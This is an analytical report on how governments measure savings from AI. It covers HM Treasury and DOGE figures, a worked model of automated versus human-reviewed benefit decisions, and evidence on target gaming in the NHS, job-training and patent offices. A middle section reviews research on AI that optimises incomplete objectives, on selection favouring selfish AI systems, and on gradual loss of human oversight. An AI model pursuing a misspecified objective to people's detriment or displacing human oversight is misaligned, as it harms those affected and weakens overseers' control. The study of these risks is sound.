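Departments have also reported savings after the event. HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (October 2026) put the year's total at £16 billion, or 4.1 percent of the day-to-day budgets it covers, against a target of 2 percent. Of this, £9.2 billion was efficiencies and £7.2 billion was "savings", meaning any other cut in planned spending, such as when demand fell or ministers dropped a programme. An AI that let fewer staff process the same claims would count as an efficiency.

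The release meets some of the five tests. Departments had to document a baseline, and they reported efficiencies net of the cost of achieving them, but they supplied the figures themselves. Treasury officials checked the data with departmental finance teams, but the National Audit Office, which audits central government, did not audit it.

Costs to the public are harder to see in these accounts. The Department for Work and Pensions reported saving about £24 million by improving its online services so that fewer people telephoned. Some of those people surely found what they needed online, but others may have given up, which would also lower the department's telephone bill. Telling these groups apart would require a survey of people who stopped calling.

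Only £366 million, or 4.0 percent of the efficiencies, came under "technology and digital transformation". This is less than 1 percent of £45 billion, but the comparison is rough because the larger figure is a potential saving and covers more of the public sector. The category is also a poor measure of savings from AI. It includes the retirement of old computer systems, which has little to do with AI, and excludes digital redesign of processes and cuts in headcount, which fall under separate categories worth £2.6 billion and £1.9 billion. A further £2.4 billion, mostly from NHS England, has no breakdown. AI may have produced more than £366 million or much less. A Treasury that expects AI to deliver efficiencies could settle this by asking departments to report savings from AI separately.

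### A savings claim that auditors could check

One American savings claim, unrelated to AI, fails nearly every step. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up in January 2025 to cut federal spending, listed its claimed savings on a website called the Wall of Receipts. By July 2026, the total for cancelled contracts, grants and leases was $110 billion. Auditors from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, tried to reproduce that total for GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026).

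DOGE measured its savings against the wrong baseline. It said it calculated the saving on a contract as the most the government could have spent on it, including optional extensions, minus the amount committed so far. Agencies may never have intended to spend that maximum. Of the 264 leases on the list, 108 were already on their way to termination when DOGE began. DOGE also left out the cost of ending contracts early, and it followed its own formula for only 27.5 percent of the contract savings it claimed.

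Other claimed savings never existed, or the spending had moved to a new contract. DOGE claimed $1.7 billion from a contract for computer support at military clinics, but the Defense Department neither ended nor reduced that contract. DOGE also claimed $28 million from a contract for modernising financial management, but the Air Force later gave the same contractor a new $27.4 million contract to complete the same work. Agencies had released $77.8 million from the 21 contracts that the auditors examined closely, while DOGE had claimed $5.7 billion for just two of them.

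The auditors separate cost savings, such as money an agency has taken back from a contract, from cost avoidance, such as a lower ceiling on what it may spend later. Cost avoidance may never become a saving, because the agency can raise the ceiling again. The same caution applies to an AI project that promises to avoid future hiring.

But DOGE published a list of individual items, which let the auditors catch the clinic contract. The Treasury's definitions are far better, but it publishes only totals by department and category with a handful of examples, so an outsider can't test a particular claim. An office that reports savings from AI should combine definitions like the Treasury's with an itemized list of each system's baseline, costs and result.

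### Why savings are still worth measuring

Governments should still count savings, because other measures can be worse. Users in the cross-government trial rated their satisfaction with Copilot at 7.7 out of 10, but people can enjoy a tool that does little for the service. The business department's diaries showed that Copilot slowed down scheduling. Without a measure that could show time lost as well as time saved, managers might have kept encouraging staff to use it for scheduling.

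Targets can also make savings figures more reliable, if someone has to show how they will meet them. HM Treasury's *OVfM Evaluation*, a review of the UK's Office for Value for Money, found that earlier efficiency targets had lacked specific delivery plans and any reporting process to track them. Departments have since drawn up such plans. The Treasury was judging its own initiative, but Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, had no such stake in it. He considers the current plans "more soundly based" than previous efforts and thinks parts of government could aim higher, according to *Government efficiency plans could be more ambitious, says NAO boss* (Markson, 2026).

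If the benefits office in the example refuses to count anything, it can't tell whether some of the £70,000 a year it spends on the AI would do more good paying for another caseworker. A useless system harms the people waiting for a decision, just as a careless one does. Checking needn't be expensive. An office about to buy 100 licences can first give 50 to staff chosen at random, then compare them after three months with the 50 who went without, using its own records of completed claims and successful appeals rather than staff estimates of time saved.

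## Work out which design a savings metric will favour

An office that relies on an accurate savings figure can still choose the worse of two designs. To predict when this will happen, an auditor needs the running cost and error rate of each design, the cost of a typical error, and how much of that cost the office pays from its own budget.

### Two designs compared

This invented case uses different figures from the earlier ones. An office makes 100,000 decisions a year at £20 each in staff time, or £2 million in total. In Design A, software decides every case without human review, at £2 a decision, and gets 6 percent wrong. Design B uses the same software but sends the least certain fifth of cases to a human reviewer. Each review costs £15, which adds an average of £3 per decision, so B costs £5 a decision. It gets 3 percent wrong.

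| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost per decision | £2 | £5 |
| Measured saving per year | £1.8 million | £1.5 million |
| Wrong decisions per year | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Cost of errors per decision, at £150 an error | £9 | £4.50 |
| Full cost per decision | £11 | £9.50 |

Design A saves £300,000 a year more than design B. But if each wrong decision costs £150 in appeals, delay and hardship, B's full cost is £150,000 a year lower than A's.

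The £150 is the least certain figure in the table, so it helps to know how far it could fall before the answer changed. The two designs have the same full cost when 2 + 0.06h = 5 + 0.03h, where h is the cost of an error in pounds, which gives h = 100. Dividing the £300,000 the office spends on review by the 3,000 errors that review prevents gives the same figure. An auditor who can't put an exact price on an error may still be confident about whether it costs more than £100.

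The finance director sees only the part of h that reaches the office's budget. If that part is a share s, B looks cheaper to the office only when s × £150 is more than £100, so the office must bear over two thirds of the cost of its errors. For any pair of designs the condition is

s > (cost of B − cost of A) ÷ (h × (error rate of A − error rate of B)),

with both costs per decision. Suppose the office pays £50 towards each error, for handling the appeal, and the tribunal and the claimant bear the other £100. To the office, A then costs £5 a decision and B £6.50. A finance director who counted every error, but only at the price the office pays, would still choose A.

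We can use the same arithmetic to predict how much review an office will keep if it never considers A. If an error costs £150, a £15 review is worth buying when the reviewer has more than a 10 percent chance of correcting a mistake. For an office that pays only £50 per error, the chance must exceed 30 percent. B's reviewers correct 15 percent of the cases they see, so the average review is worth more than £15 to the public but less than that to the office. Such an office would probably keep a small team to review the most doubtful cases and describe the system, correctly, as having human review.

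### Rewarding one task out of two

Economists have studied this problem in ordinary jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants a worker to do two things but can measure only one. The worker's pay is αx + β, where β is a fixed wage, x is measured performance and α is the reward for each unit of it. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best reward is

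α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂).

Here B₁ is what a little more effort on the measured task is worth to the employer, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The fraction comes from the worker's costs of effort and is the amount of effort that each extra unit of effort on the measured task takes away from the unmeasured one.

Suppose the measured task is cutting costs and the unmeasured task is catching errors. If every hour a manager spends cutting costs is an hour lost to catching errors, the fraction is 1. If the two tasks are also equally valuable at the margin, α is zero and the employer should pay nothing extra for savings. If the tasks help each other, the fraction is negative and the reward should rise. For example, software that spots duplicate applications may reduce both costs and errors.

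Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder takes care. They show that if a job done with no care is worth nothing, the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would draw all the builder's attention to the deadline.

This result doesn't justify abolishing savings targets in the invented office, because A, which still gets 94 percent of its decisions right, is far from worthless. The model also assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, until it stops being pleasant. That may be true of a salaried manager who takes pride in getting claims right, but it is less likely to be true of a supplier that has to pay reviewers out of a flat fee. A fixed price alone therefore probably won't protect review in the supplier's case.

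Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer does better to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. In an office, this would mean the manager who has to find savings doesn't control the reviewers' hours.

### Cutting costs under an incomplete contract

A buyer can't list everything that matters in a contract. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask what follows from this when a government decides whether to hire a private company to run a service such as a prison. The provider can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. The value of the service to the public and the cost of providing it are

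B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i) and C = C₀ − c(e),

so cost cutting saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Neither side can prove the level of quality to a court.

The public is best served if the provider stops cutting where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, the point at which the last unit of effort saves just enough to cover its own cost and the harm it does. A private contractor keeps the saving and needs nobody's permission, so it continues until c′(e) = 1, without counting the harm, b′(e). Public employees need approval for any change and receive only part of the gain, so they cut too little and also put too little effort into improving the service.

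In the model, private contractors' costs are always lower, while their quality can be higher or lower. Hart and colleagues think contractors arguably do better on both cost and quality in most cases. Contracting out works well when cost cutting does little harm. It also works when customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, because a contractor that lets quality slip then loses money. But someone whose benefit claim is refused usually can't go elsewhere.

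In the invented case, dropping review saves £3 a decision but does £4.50 of harm. Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from a cut never exceeds the saving, although they mention badly trained prison guards as a possible exception. Their contractor takes worthwhile cuts too far, whereas the office that moves from B to A should not make its cut at all. Their assumption that nobody can prove quality is also too pessimistic for many AI systems. An office can recheck a sample of decisions and write the resulting error rate into a contract, which is much harder to do for guards' treatment of prisoners.

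### Objectives that omit something valued

Similar reasoning applies when software responds to the incentive. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) links Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to the problem of specifying an AI's objective, because in both cases optimising what is measurable can produce something other than what the employer or user wanted.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a formal version. In their model, resources are limited and the AI's objective includes only some of the features of the world that a person cares about. They derive the exact conditions under which pursuing such an objective indefinitely makes the person's situation arbitrarily bad.

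Suppose the office cares about cost, speed, accuracy and clear explanations, but scores its system only on cost and speed. The first savings may harm nobody, because they come from no longer making staff type the same details twice. Once no such waste remains, any further saving has to make accuracy or explanations worse. Harmless early savings are therefore poor evidence that later ones will be harmless too.

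The model's result depends on pushing "indefinitely", which offices don't do. Even if every decision were wrong, at £150 each the damage would be disastrous but limited to £15 million a year. Ministers or courts would presumably step in long before that. The model is therefore a better guide to the direction in which an incomplete target pushes an office than to how far the office will go.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two remedies, letting the objective refer to every feature or letting the person revise it over time. A yearly review would be a simple way to revise the savings metric, but somebody has to notice what has got worse. B's reviewers can report that the software misreads a certain kind of payslip. An office that has moved to A must wait for appeals to reveal such errors, so it has lost some of the information it would need to correct its metric.

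### How the cheaper design spreads

In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), Smaldino and McElreath stress that poor research methods can spread with "no conscious strategizing nor cheating". Methods that lead to more publications survive, whether or not the scientists using them know the methods are poor.

To see how this might work with savings, suppose half of all offices use A and half use B. Suppose also that each renewal multiplies the odds of an office having A rather than B by the ratio of their measured savings, 1.8/1.5 = 1.2. After n renewals, the odds are 1.2ⁿ to 1. A's share rises from 50 percent to about 71 percent after five renewals and 86 percent after ten.

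The baseline affects the speed but not the £300,000 gap between the designs. If each decision had cost £10 by hand, the savings would be £800,000 and £500,000, the odds would grow by a factor of 1.6 each round, and A would reach 91 percent in five rounds. Under this rule, review comes under more pressure when the software saves less.

Renewals are also infrequent. With four-year contracts, ten rounds take forty years, so the gentle rule in this example would hardly matter to anyone now in office. The process is much quicker if buyers always take the largest saving, because A then wins everywhere in one round. It is also quicker if suppliers and managers cut review without waiting for a renewal.

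Measuring savings by full cost reverses the result. Suppose the caseworkers who used to decide every case also got 3 percent wrong, so that the full cost of a decision was £24.50. A then saves £1.35 million and B saves £1.5 million. The odds of A shrink by a tenth each round, and its share falls to 26 percent after ten rounds.

Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, argue that bad methods need not win, even under pressure to publish. In their model, laboratories can spend effort on theory to choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true, and they find that this option promotes better science. The nearest equivalent for an office is better targeting of review. If B's reviewers could correct the same 3,000 errors by reading 10,000 files instead of 20,000, B would cost £3.50 a decision, and A's share after ten rounds would be 70 percent instead of 86. Better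 targeting would therefore slow A's growth but not stop it. A laboratory that chooses its hypotheses well presumably gets more findings to publish, but an office scored on savings gets no credit for preventing errors.

### Does competition remove people from decisions?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, including AI systems. He predicts that competition between companies and between countries will create similar pressure throughout society, leading people to hand more and more decisions to AIs. He also predicts that the AIs that succeed will tend to be selfish, pursuing their own interests with little regard for humans.

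These predictions need separate evidence, and the word "selfish" can obscure the difference between them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, applies the word to any trait that expands AI's influence to people's detriment, such as being harder to interpret. By that definition A is more selfish than B, although they differ only in staffing and use the same software.

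In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they compare it to the breeding of dogs and cattle. They argue that wild animals became selfish because nobody chose which of them reproduced, whereas developers and customers choose which AIs to copy and can choose obedient ones. They therefore see no reason to expect selfish AI unless systems start to reproduce without human supervision. They add that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines, for example, compete on safety because passengers demand it, regulators enforce standards, and accidents lead to expensive lawsuits. The failures that the Lockerbie bombing exposed at Pan Am contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

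This is a good reply to the prediction of selfish AI, but a weak one to the prediction that people will hand over decisions. People who breed AI for low cost will get low-cost AI, and Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". The invented benefits office also lacks most of what made flying safer. A plane crash makes the news, and passengers can book with another airline, but a wrongly refused claimant has no other office to go to and may never learn that the refusal was a mistake.

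In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because testers see only how a complex system behaves and can miss rare, catastrophic failures. A savings figure is a much cruder test because it can miss common failures too.

Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* answers another of their objections by arguing that many independent breeders with different tastes make it less likely that AIs will all develop the same trait. This depends on the tastes really being different. Forty councils that must all show a cashable return within three years behave more like one breeder than forty. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to assess the whole system around a model, not just the model, which is also the only way to tell A from B.

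In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could permanently lose influence, and eventually go extinct, even if AI isn't selfish. In their account, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human workers, taxpayers and officials. As AI replaces human labour, the second reason weakens. Firms that keep strict human oversight would probably lose to firms that don't, and governments would have a fiscal motive to automate administration. Economic power could then shape politics and culture, which would make the change harder to resist.

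The worry Kulveit and colleagues raise would remain even if A made fewer mistakes than B. Human officials can question an order or use discretion, and a government that no longer needs them loses that restraint. The full cost calculated above leaves this out, so an office could choose the design that does better on every figure in the table and still contribute slightly to the problem.

What happens in one office is a long way from that outcome, however. Their argument assumes that organisations that resist automation are displaced by others, but no rival benefits office can put this one out of business. The pressure on a public office comes through budget rules, which a government can change. Private firms face competition more directly, though they can also lose customers through their errors. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an intermediate stage, in which people compete with teams of humans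 and AI before they compete with AI alone. B is such a team, so what happens to its reviewers might be early evidence of whether the later stage is coming.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, suggest why lost oversight could be hard to restore. In their model, automating a task gets cheaper as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is w × t ÷ S, where w is the wage, t is the time it takes for a mistake to show, and S is the checkers' experience. People gain that experience by doing routine work. If they do half as much of it and simulated practice doesn't replace the rest, their experience eventually halves and the cost of checking doubles.

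In the invented office, a review would then cost £30 and B would cost £8 a decision. The break-even cost of an error would rise from £100 to £200, so if an error cost £150, A would be cheaper even on full cost. An office that chose A for a bad reason could find years later that going back to B no longer made sense. Catalini and colleagues support this with equations, not measurements, and reviewers' skills may fade more slowly than the model implies. One of their remedies is to make whoever deploys an AI pay for the risks it creates. In the invented case, this would raise the office's share of error costs towards two thirds.

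In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a trend may slow, split or reverse. The public systems that ended after protests, press coverage and lawsuits partly support his objection. But resistance can be slow, as with Robodebt, and people can resist only the errors they know about.

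Jedlička also overstates his case a little, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that it may fail or move the problem, for example when citizens who have lost their wages come to depend on the state. Neither side has measured how strong the opposing forces are. The narrower claim about offices is easier to defend, since it assumes only that the buyer compares savings and that somebody else bears the consequences of errors.

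### When a savings metric does no harm

If the office pays for its own errors, savings and full cost lead to the same choice. The charge has to come out of the same budget, soon enough to affect the decision, and be high enough to make up for errors that people never complain about. Suppose a tribunal charges the office £150 for every decision it overturns, but only a third of wrongly refused claimants appeal and win. The office then pays an average of £50 an error and still prefers A. The tribunal would have to charge more than £300 for each overturned decision to bring the average above £100.

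Some errors affect the office's budget even without such a charge. If the office pays benefits from its own funds, a wrong approval costs it money, while a wrong refusal saves it money until somebody appeals. An office judged on savings would then have good reason to keep reviewers on approvals and take them off refusals. The review team could stay the same size while doing much less for claimants.

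A savings metric also does no harm when review adds nothing. If B's reviewers approve whatever the software suggests, B's error rate stays at 6 percent and the office wastes £300,000 a year on them. Reviewers who catch a few mistakes may not be worth their cost either. Review costs £3 a decision and an error costs £150, so reviewers save money only if they lower the error rate by more than two percentage points. If they only reduce it from 6 to 5 percent, B's full cost is £12.50 a decision against £11 for A, and the finance director is right to choose A.

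Better software can have the same effect. Once A's own error rate falls below 2 percent, reviewing a fifth of all cases costs more than it saves at these prices, even if reviewers catch every mistake. The office could still review fewer cases, since a £15 review is worthwhile for any file with more than a 10 percent chance of a correctable error.

All these results depend on the average cost of an error, which rare but severe cases can raise considerably. If one error in fifty causes a family to lose its home, costing them £5,000, and the rest cost £150 each, the average rises to £247. At that average, reviewers need to lower the error rate by only 1.2 percentage points.

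The office also needs to know A's error rate, and A has no reviewers to report it. Rechecking 1,000 randomly chosen decisions a year at £15 each would cost £15,000, or 15p for every decision the office makes. That sample is large enough to distinguish a 6 percent error rate from a 2 percent one, provided the people rechecking the decisions can recognise a wrong one.

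## Compare with the record of targets and audits in public services

Simple arithmetic implies that an office will cut review when somebody else pays for its errors. Governments have used numerical targets to manage hospitals, ambulance services and job-training centres for decades, so there is also a record of how managers responded to this kind of pressure. The cases below don't involve AI, and most of the targets concerned waiting times or jobs found, not money saved. They are still the best evidence on how often people game a target, whether the target does some good anyway, and how long the gaming takes to detect.

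### The English health targets

From 2001 the Department of Health gave each National Health Service (NHS) organisation in England a yearly rating of zero to three stars. The rating combined about 50 kinds of target, and a few, including waiting times, mattered most. Managers of badly rated hospitals could lose their jobs, while well-rated hospitals got more freedom from central control. Bevan and Hood call this regime "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet planning in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

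Reported performance improved quickly. From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 percent. By the end of the first year that the target counted towards star ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70 percent. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3 percent did, although more people were coming in.

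Some of the reported improvement was not real. Health inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. In accurate records, the number of responses falls unevenly as response times get longer. These services' records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had rewritten times between eight and nine minutes. Services also differed in when they started the clock and which calls they classed as life-threatening. Some classed fewer than 10 percent of emergency calls that way, and others more than 50 percent.

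Hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department in 2004–05, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said they had. Patients can misremember, so the gap doesn't prove that hospitals falsified anything. But doctors reported that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls.

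### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

Bevan and Hood sort gaming into three kinds, all of which were familiar from the Soviet economy.

A *ratchet effect* occurs when this year's result sets next year's target. Soviet factory directors learned to beat the plan by 5 percent but never by 25, because a large surplus would have led to a much harder plan. Researchers also found clear ratchet effects in cost targets for English health care in the 1990s, the closest of the health examples to a savings metric. Suppose a benefits office must save £200,000 and discovers that it could save £300,000. If the finance ministry bases the next target on what the office reports, the finance director does better to report £210,000 and keep £90,000 in reserve. The hidden reserve is bad for taxpayers, though it might pay for reviewers whose jobs would have been at risk in a later round.

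A *threshold effect* occurs when nobody gains by going far beyond a fixed target. Managers below the target try harder, while those above it can let performance slip. Ambulance services aimed to meet their 75 percent target but not to exceed it. There were strong allegations that some met it by moving depots from the countryside to towns, which would have left rural patients waiting longer. A single national target avoids the ratchet, since no manager's success raises it, but it strengthens the threshold effect. Basing each organisation's target on its own past performance weakens the threshold effect but creates the ratchet.

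*Output distortion* means meeting a target at the expense of something that nobody measures. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Clinical incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and this is probably an underestimate. An office that drops human review to report a larger saving distorts its output in the same way.

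When an organisation reports that it has met a target, the ministry can't tell from the report whether the service is good all round. Unmeasured work may have suffered, staff may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or somebody may have altered the figures. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organisations had gamed a target. That range is rough, because nobody audited the data systematically and most of the evidence emerged by chance.

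### England compared with Scotland

Targets shortened waits in England as well as producing false figures, as a comparison with Scotland shows. The two countries shared a health policy until 1999, when a new Scottish administration took over responsibility for the NHS in Scotland from the UK government. England then set and enforced a maximum wait for non-emergency hospital treatment, which it cut in stages from 18 months to six by the end of 2005. Scotland kept a 12-month guarantee without strong sanctions.

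Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared how waits changed in England and Scotland between 1997 and 2004. They took waiting times from hospital discharge records, which neither government used to judge managers, so hospitals had less reason to alter them. Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days, and the wait that only one patient in ten exceeded fell by 55 days. English hospitals also admitted 11 percent more non-emergency patients, with no sign that they treated fewer emergencies.

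Patient deaths did not rise either. Relative to Scotland, the share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points overall and by 2.1 points after a heart attack. It isn't obvious why a target for planned operations would save heart attack patients, and the researchers found no effect on deaths in either direction when they compared English hospitals under more and less pressure. It is safer to conclude that the targets did no measurable harm to the patients hospitals treated. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) uses Wales for the comparison instead and, according to Propper and colleagues, also found that targets reduced waits.

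The researchers also looked for gaming, and found no clear evidence that hospitals had moved less urgent patients up the queue because those patients were about to breach the target. But hospitals did take people off the list. Patients suspended as unfit or unavailable stopped counting until the suspension ended, and those removed altogether stopped counting permanently.

Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would breach the target within three months unless the hospital treated them. A hospital at the 90th percentile of pressure admitted about 400 more patients a quarter than one at the 10th. It also suspended about 70 more and removed about 180 more from the waiting list. So for every eight extra patients admitted because of the target, about five extra left the count through suspension or removal. Some of these patients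 no longer needed treatment or had received it elsewhere, and suspended patients later returned to the list. Propper and colleagues think the suspensions and removals either reflected better management of the lists or were too rare to affect patients' health overall, but they concede that their health data cover only people whom hospitals treated.

This limitation largely explains why Propper's results are so much more favourable than Bevan and Hood's. A patient who goes blind waiting for a follow-up appointment doesn't raise the number of deaths within 30 days of admission. But a few terrible cases can't show how the typical patient fared, and the comparison with Scotland is much better evidence of that. The targets achieved their main aim but did some harm to other patients, which nobody has measured.

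Scotland also shows that weak targets don't guarantee honest figures. Its published waiting lists left out patients with certain codes, such as those who had postponed treatment or whom doctors considered a low clinical priority. In December 2002 these patients made up 28 percent of the roughly 109,000 people waiting, according to *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007). The published figures showed almost nobody waiting more than 12 months, but Scotland would have missed its guarantee if it had counted patients by the English rules.

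Propper and colleagues offer some reasons why the English targets worked. Most people agreed that long waits were a problem, so staff may have treated the target as a shared mission. The government announced the tighter limits years ahead, which gave hospitals time to reorganise, and it increased health spending over the same period. A government could also announce savings targets early, but a savings target takes money away, and caseworkers are unlikely to regard a smaller payroll as their mission. The English success is therefore better evidence for targets on claimants' waiting times or wrong decisions than for targets on savings.

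### Job-training centres and the reporting date

From 1982 the US government paid more than 620 local centres to train poor jobseekers under the Job Training Partnership Act. The Department of Labor judged each centre mainly by the share of trainees who had a job on the day they officially left the programme, and centres that beat their standard received a modest budget increase. A centre could wait up to 90 days after the training ended to declare that a trainee had left.

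*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) examines how centres used those 90 days. Courty and Marschke summarise the results in a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011). Centres tended to record trainees with jobs as having left as soon as training ended, and to keep unemployed trainees on the books until they found work or the 90 days ran out. This raised the measured employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 percent without any improvement in the training.

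The end of the financial year gave centres another choice. Let S be the standard, N the number of trainees a centre has reported so far and E the number of those with jobs. The centre can report

E ÷ S − N

more unemployed trainees and still meet the standard. For example, suppose the standard is 60 percent and the centre has reported 100 trainees, 66 of them employed. It can add 66 ÷ 0.6 − 100 = 10 unemployed trainees this year, and it holds the rest over until next year. If only 50 of the 100 had jobs, the centre would have lost its award whatever it did, so it would report all its unemployed trainees at once and start the new year without them. The records fit this pattern. Among trainees who finished in the last three months of the year, centres reported the unemployed ones sooner if they were doing either very well or very badly against the standard.

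Courty and Marschke infer that managing the figures took staff time away from training. Centres that manipulated the dates more did less to raise their trainees' earnings. That finding alone is weak evidence, because badly run centres might both manipulate dates and train people poorly. But centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who trained in June gained less.

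They could measure these effects only because 16 centres had taken part in an experiment that randomly assigned applicants to training. The experiment took seven years and cost over $21 million, so the department could hardly judge every centre this way every year. It compromised by relying on a number that was available immediately, and an office that judges AI by this year's savings does the same.

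The department was slow to correct its measure. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) describes a cycle in which officials set a measure, local managers learn to game it, officials find out and change it, and managers learn to game the new one. Around 1990 the department switched to measures taken three months after trainees left. There is some evidence that centres then offered quick fixes, such as transport allowances, to keep people employed until the new measurement date.

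One part of this history supports savings metrics. In the early years the department also judged centres by how much they spent for each trainee who found a job. Officials dropped this measure because they believed it discouraged longer training. They were right, and centres then offered more vocational training in classrooms, the longest and most expensive of the main kinds. But classroom training also raised earnings the least, so the average benefit to trainees fell. The cost measure had discouraged expensive training that did little good, and a savings metric could likewise discourage human review that catches few mistakes.

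Courty and Marschke also propose a test for gaming that auditors of AI could borrow. If people game a measure, it should track the real goal less closely once rewards depend on it. They report some evidence of such a decline for the job-training measures. With forty councils, an auditor could check whether a low cost per claim went with a low error rate before savings affected renewals, and whether it still does. The auditor would need samples of rechecked decisions from both periods, so councils would have to start collecting them before adopting the metric.

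### Less time for each patent application

Patent examiners may be the closest human parallel to hurried reviewers of AI decisions. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman studied the US Patent and Trademark Office, which allots examiners hours for each application. The office reduces the allotment when it promotes examiners, on the theory that senior examiners work faster. Near the top of the scale, an examiner gets roughly half the time a junior colleague gets for the same kind of application.

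Frakes and Wasserman followed individual patent examiners through a series of promotions. Comparing senior with junior staff would have mixed the effect of time with differences in how strict examiners are. After promotions that cut the time they had for each application, the same examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The additional patents were of below-average quality, so the examiners were probably not just getting better at recognising good inventions.

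A patent examiner who rejects an application has to find earlier inventions and explain the objection, so granting is easier when time is short. In a benefits office that uses AI, agreeing with the software is easier, because a reviewer who overrides it has to work out why it was wrong and write this down. A rushed reviewer would therefore tend to refuse a claim when the software recommends it. Cutting a reviewer's time per claim can turn human review into a token sign-off while the number of reviewed claims stays the same or rises. This is an inference from a different kind of work, and the patent study doesn't show how many minutes a benefits claim needs.

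### Audit culture

Sending in more auditors to stop gaming can also fail, as the accounting scholar Michael Power warned in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audit had spread through British public life since the 1980s, and in his account much of it didn't examine the work itself. An auditor can't repeat thousands of clinical decisions, so the auditor checks that the hospital has a system for reviewing them and that the paperwork is complete, and the hospital passes by producing the paperwork. Power called such checks "rituals of verification" because they reassure people whether or not the service has improved. He also argued that organisations reshape themselves to be easier to audit, for instance by choosing goals they can document.

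Anthropologists, Strathern among them, observed this in their own universities. In *Audit Culture and Anthropology* (1999), Cris Shore and Susan Wright argued that the assessment of universities changed how academics saw themselves, because they learned to describe and plan their work in terms that assessors could score. These writers offer interpretations rather than measurements, and as academics they have a stake in how academics are inspected. But the same mechanism is easy to imagine in an office that uses AI. The office could show an auditor an oversight policy, training certificates and a signature on every decision, and the auditor still couldn't tell from them whether a reviewer had ever corrected a mistake.

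The English health service supports Power's argument because it had plenty of audit but too little of the most useful kind. Besides the main regulators and the national auditors, nearly 20 other bodies inspected or assessed parts of it. Yet nobody systematically checked the data behind the star ratings, much of which came from the organisations under assessment. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole", and they note that a suspicious observer might think central government preferred not to look, since it also wanted good results. In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, spot-checked the waiting lists of 41 NHS organisations and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

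Audit can also be defended on principle, because taxpayers are entitled to know what a service does with their money and can't inspect a hospital or benefits office themselves. The alternative is to trust the professionals, and even decent professionals can fail badly. In the 1990s very high numbers of children died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. The hospital didn't try to hide the evidence, and the official inquiry said that the staff were not bad or uncaring people. Someone wrongly refused a benefit may never see the evidence, and so has even more need of an outsider who can demand the file.

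Bevan and Hood therefore propose improving audit. They recommend auditing the performance data itself and making checks less predictable, as with speed cameras that may or may not be switched on. They also want inspectors to visit in person. Earlier research on nursing homes in the US and Australia had found that inspectors seldom left without a useful tip from staff.

### What carries over to AI

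Many of the same incentives apply to AI deployments, because managers are still accountable for the figures and can still choose what to neglect. Software changes how quickly and uniformly their choices take effect.

Ambulance staff could falsify response times only one record at a time, and inspectors found no evidence of falsification in most services. An AI system applies the same referral threshold to every claim, so individual staff can't bend it for one case or refuse to go along with it. A manager who wants fewer referrals can change one setting and affect 50,000 claims a year without asking any caseworker to do something improper. The manager can also undo the change in a day, whereas the US Department of Labor took about eight years to move away from a measure that centres were gaming. The harm from a bad AI setting therefore depends mostly on how long it takes someone to notice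 the problem.

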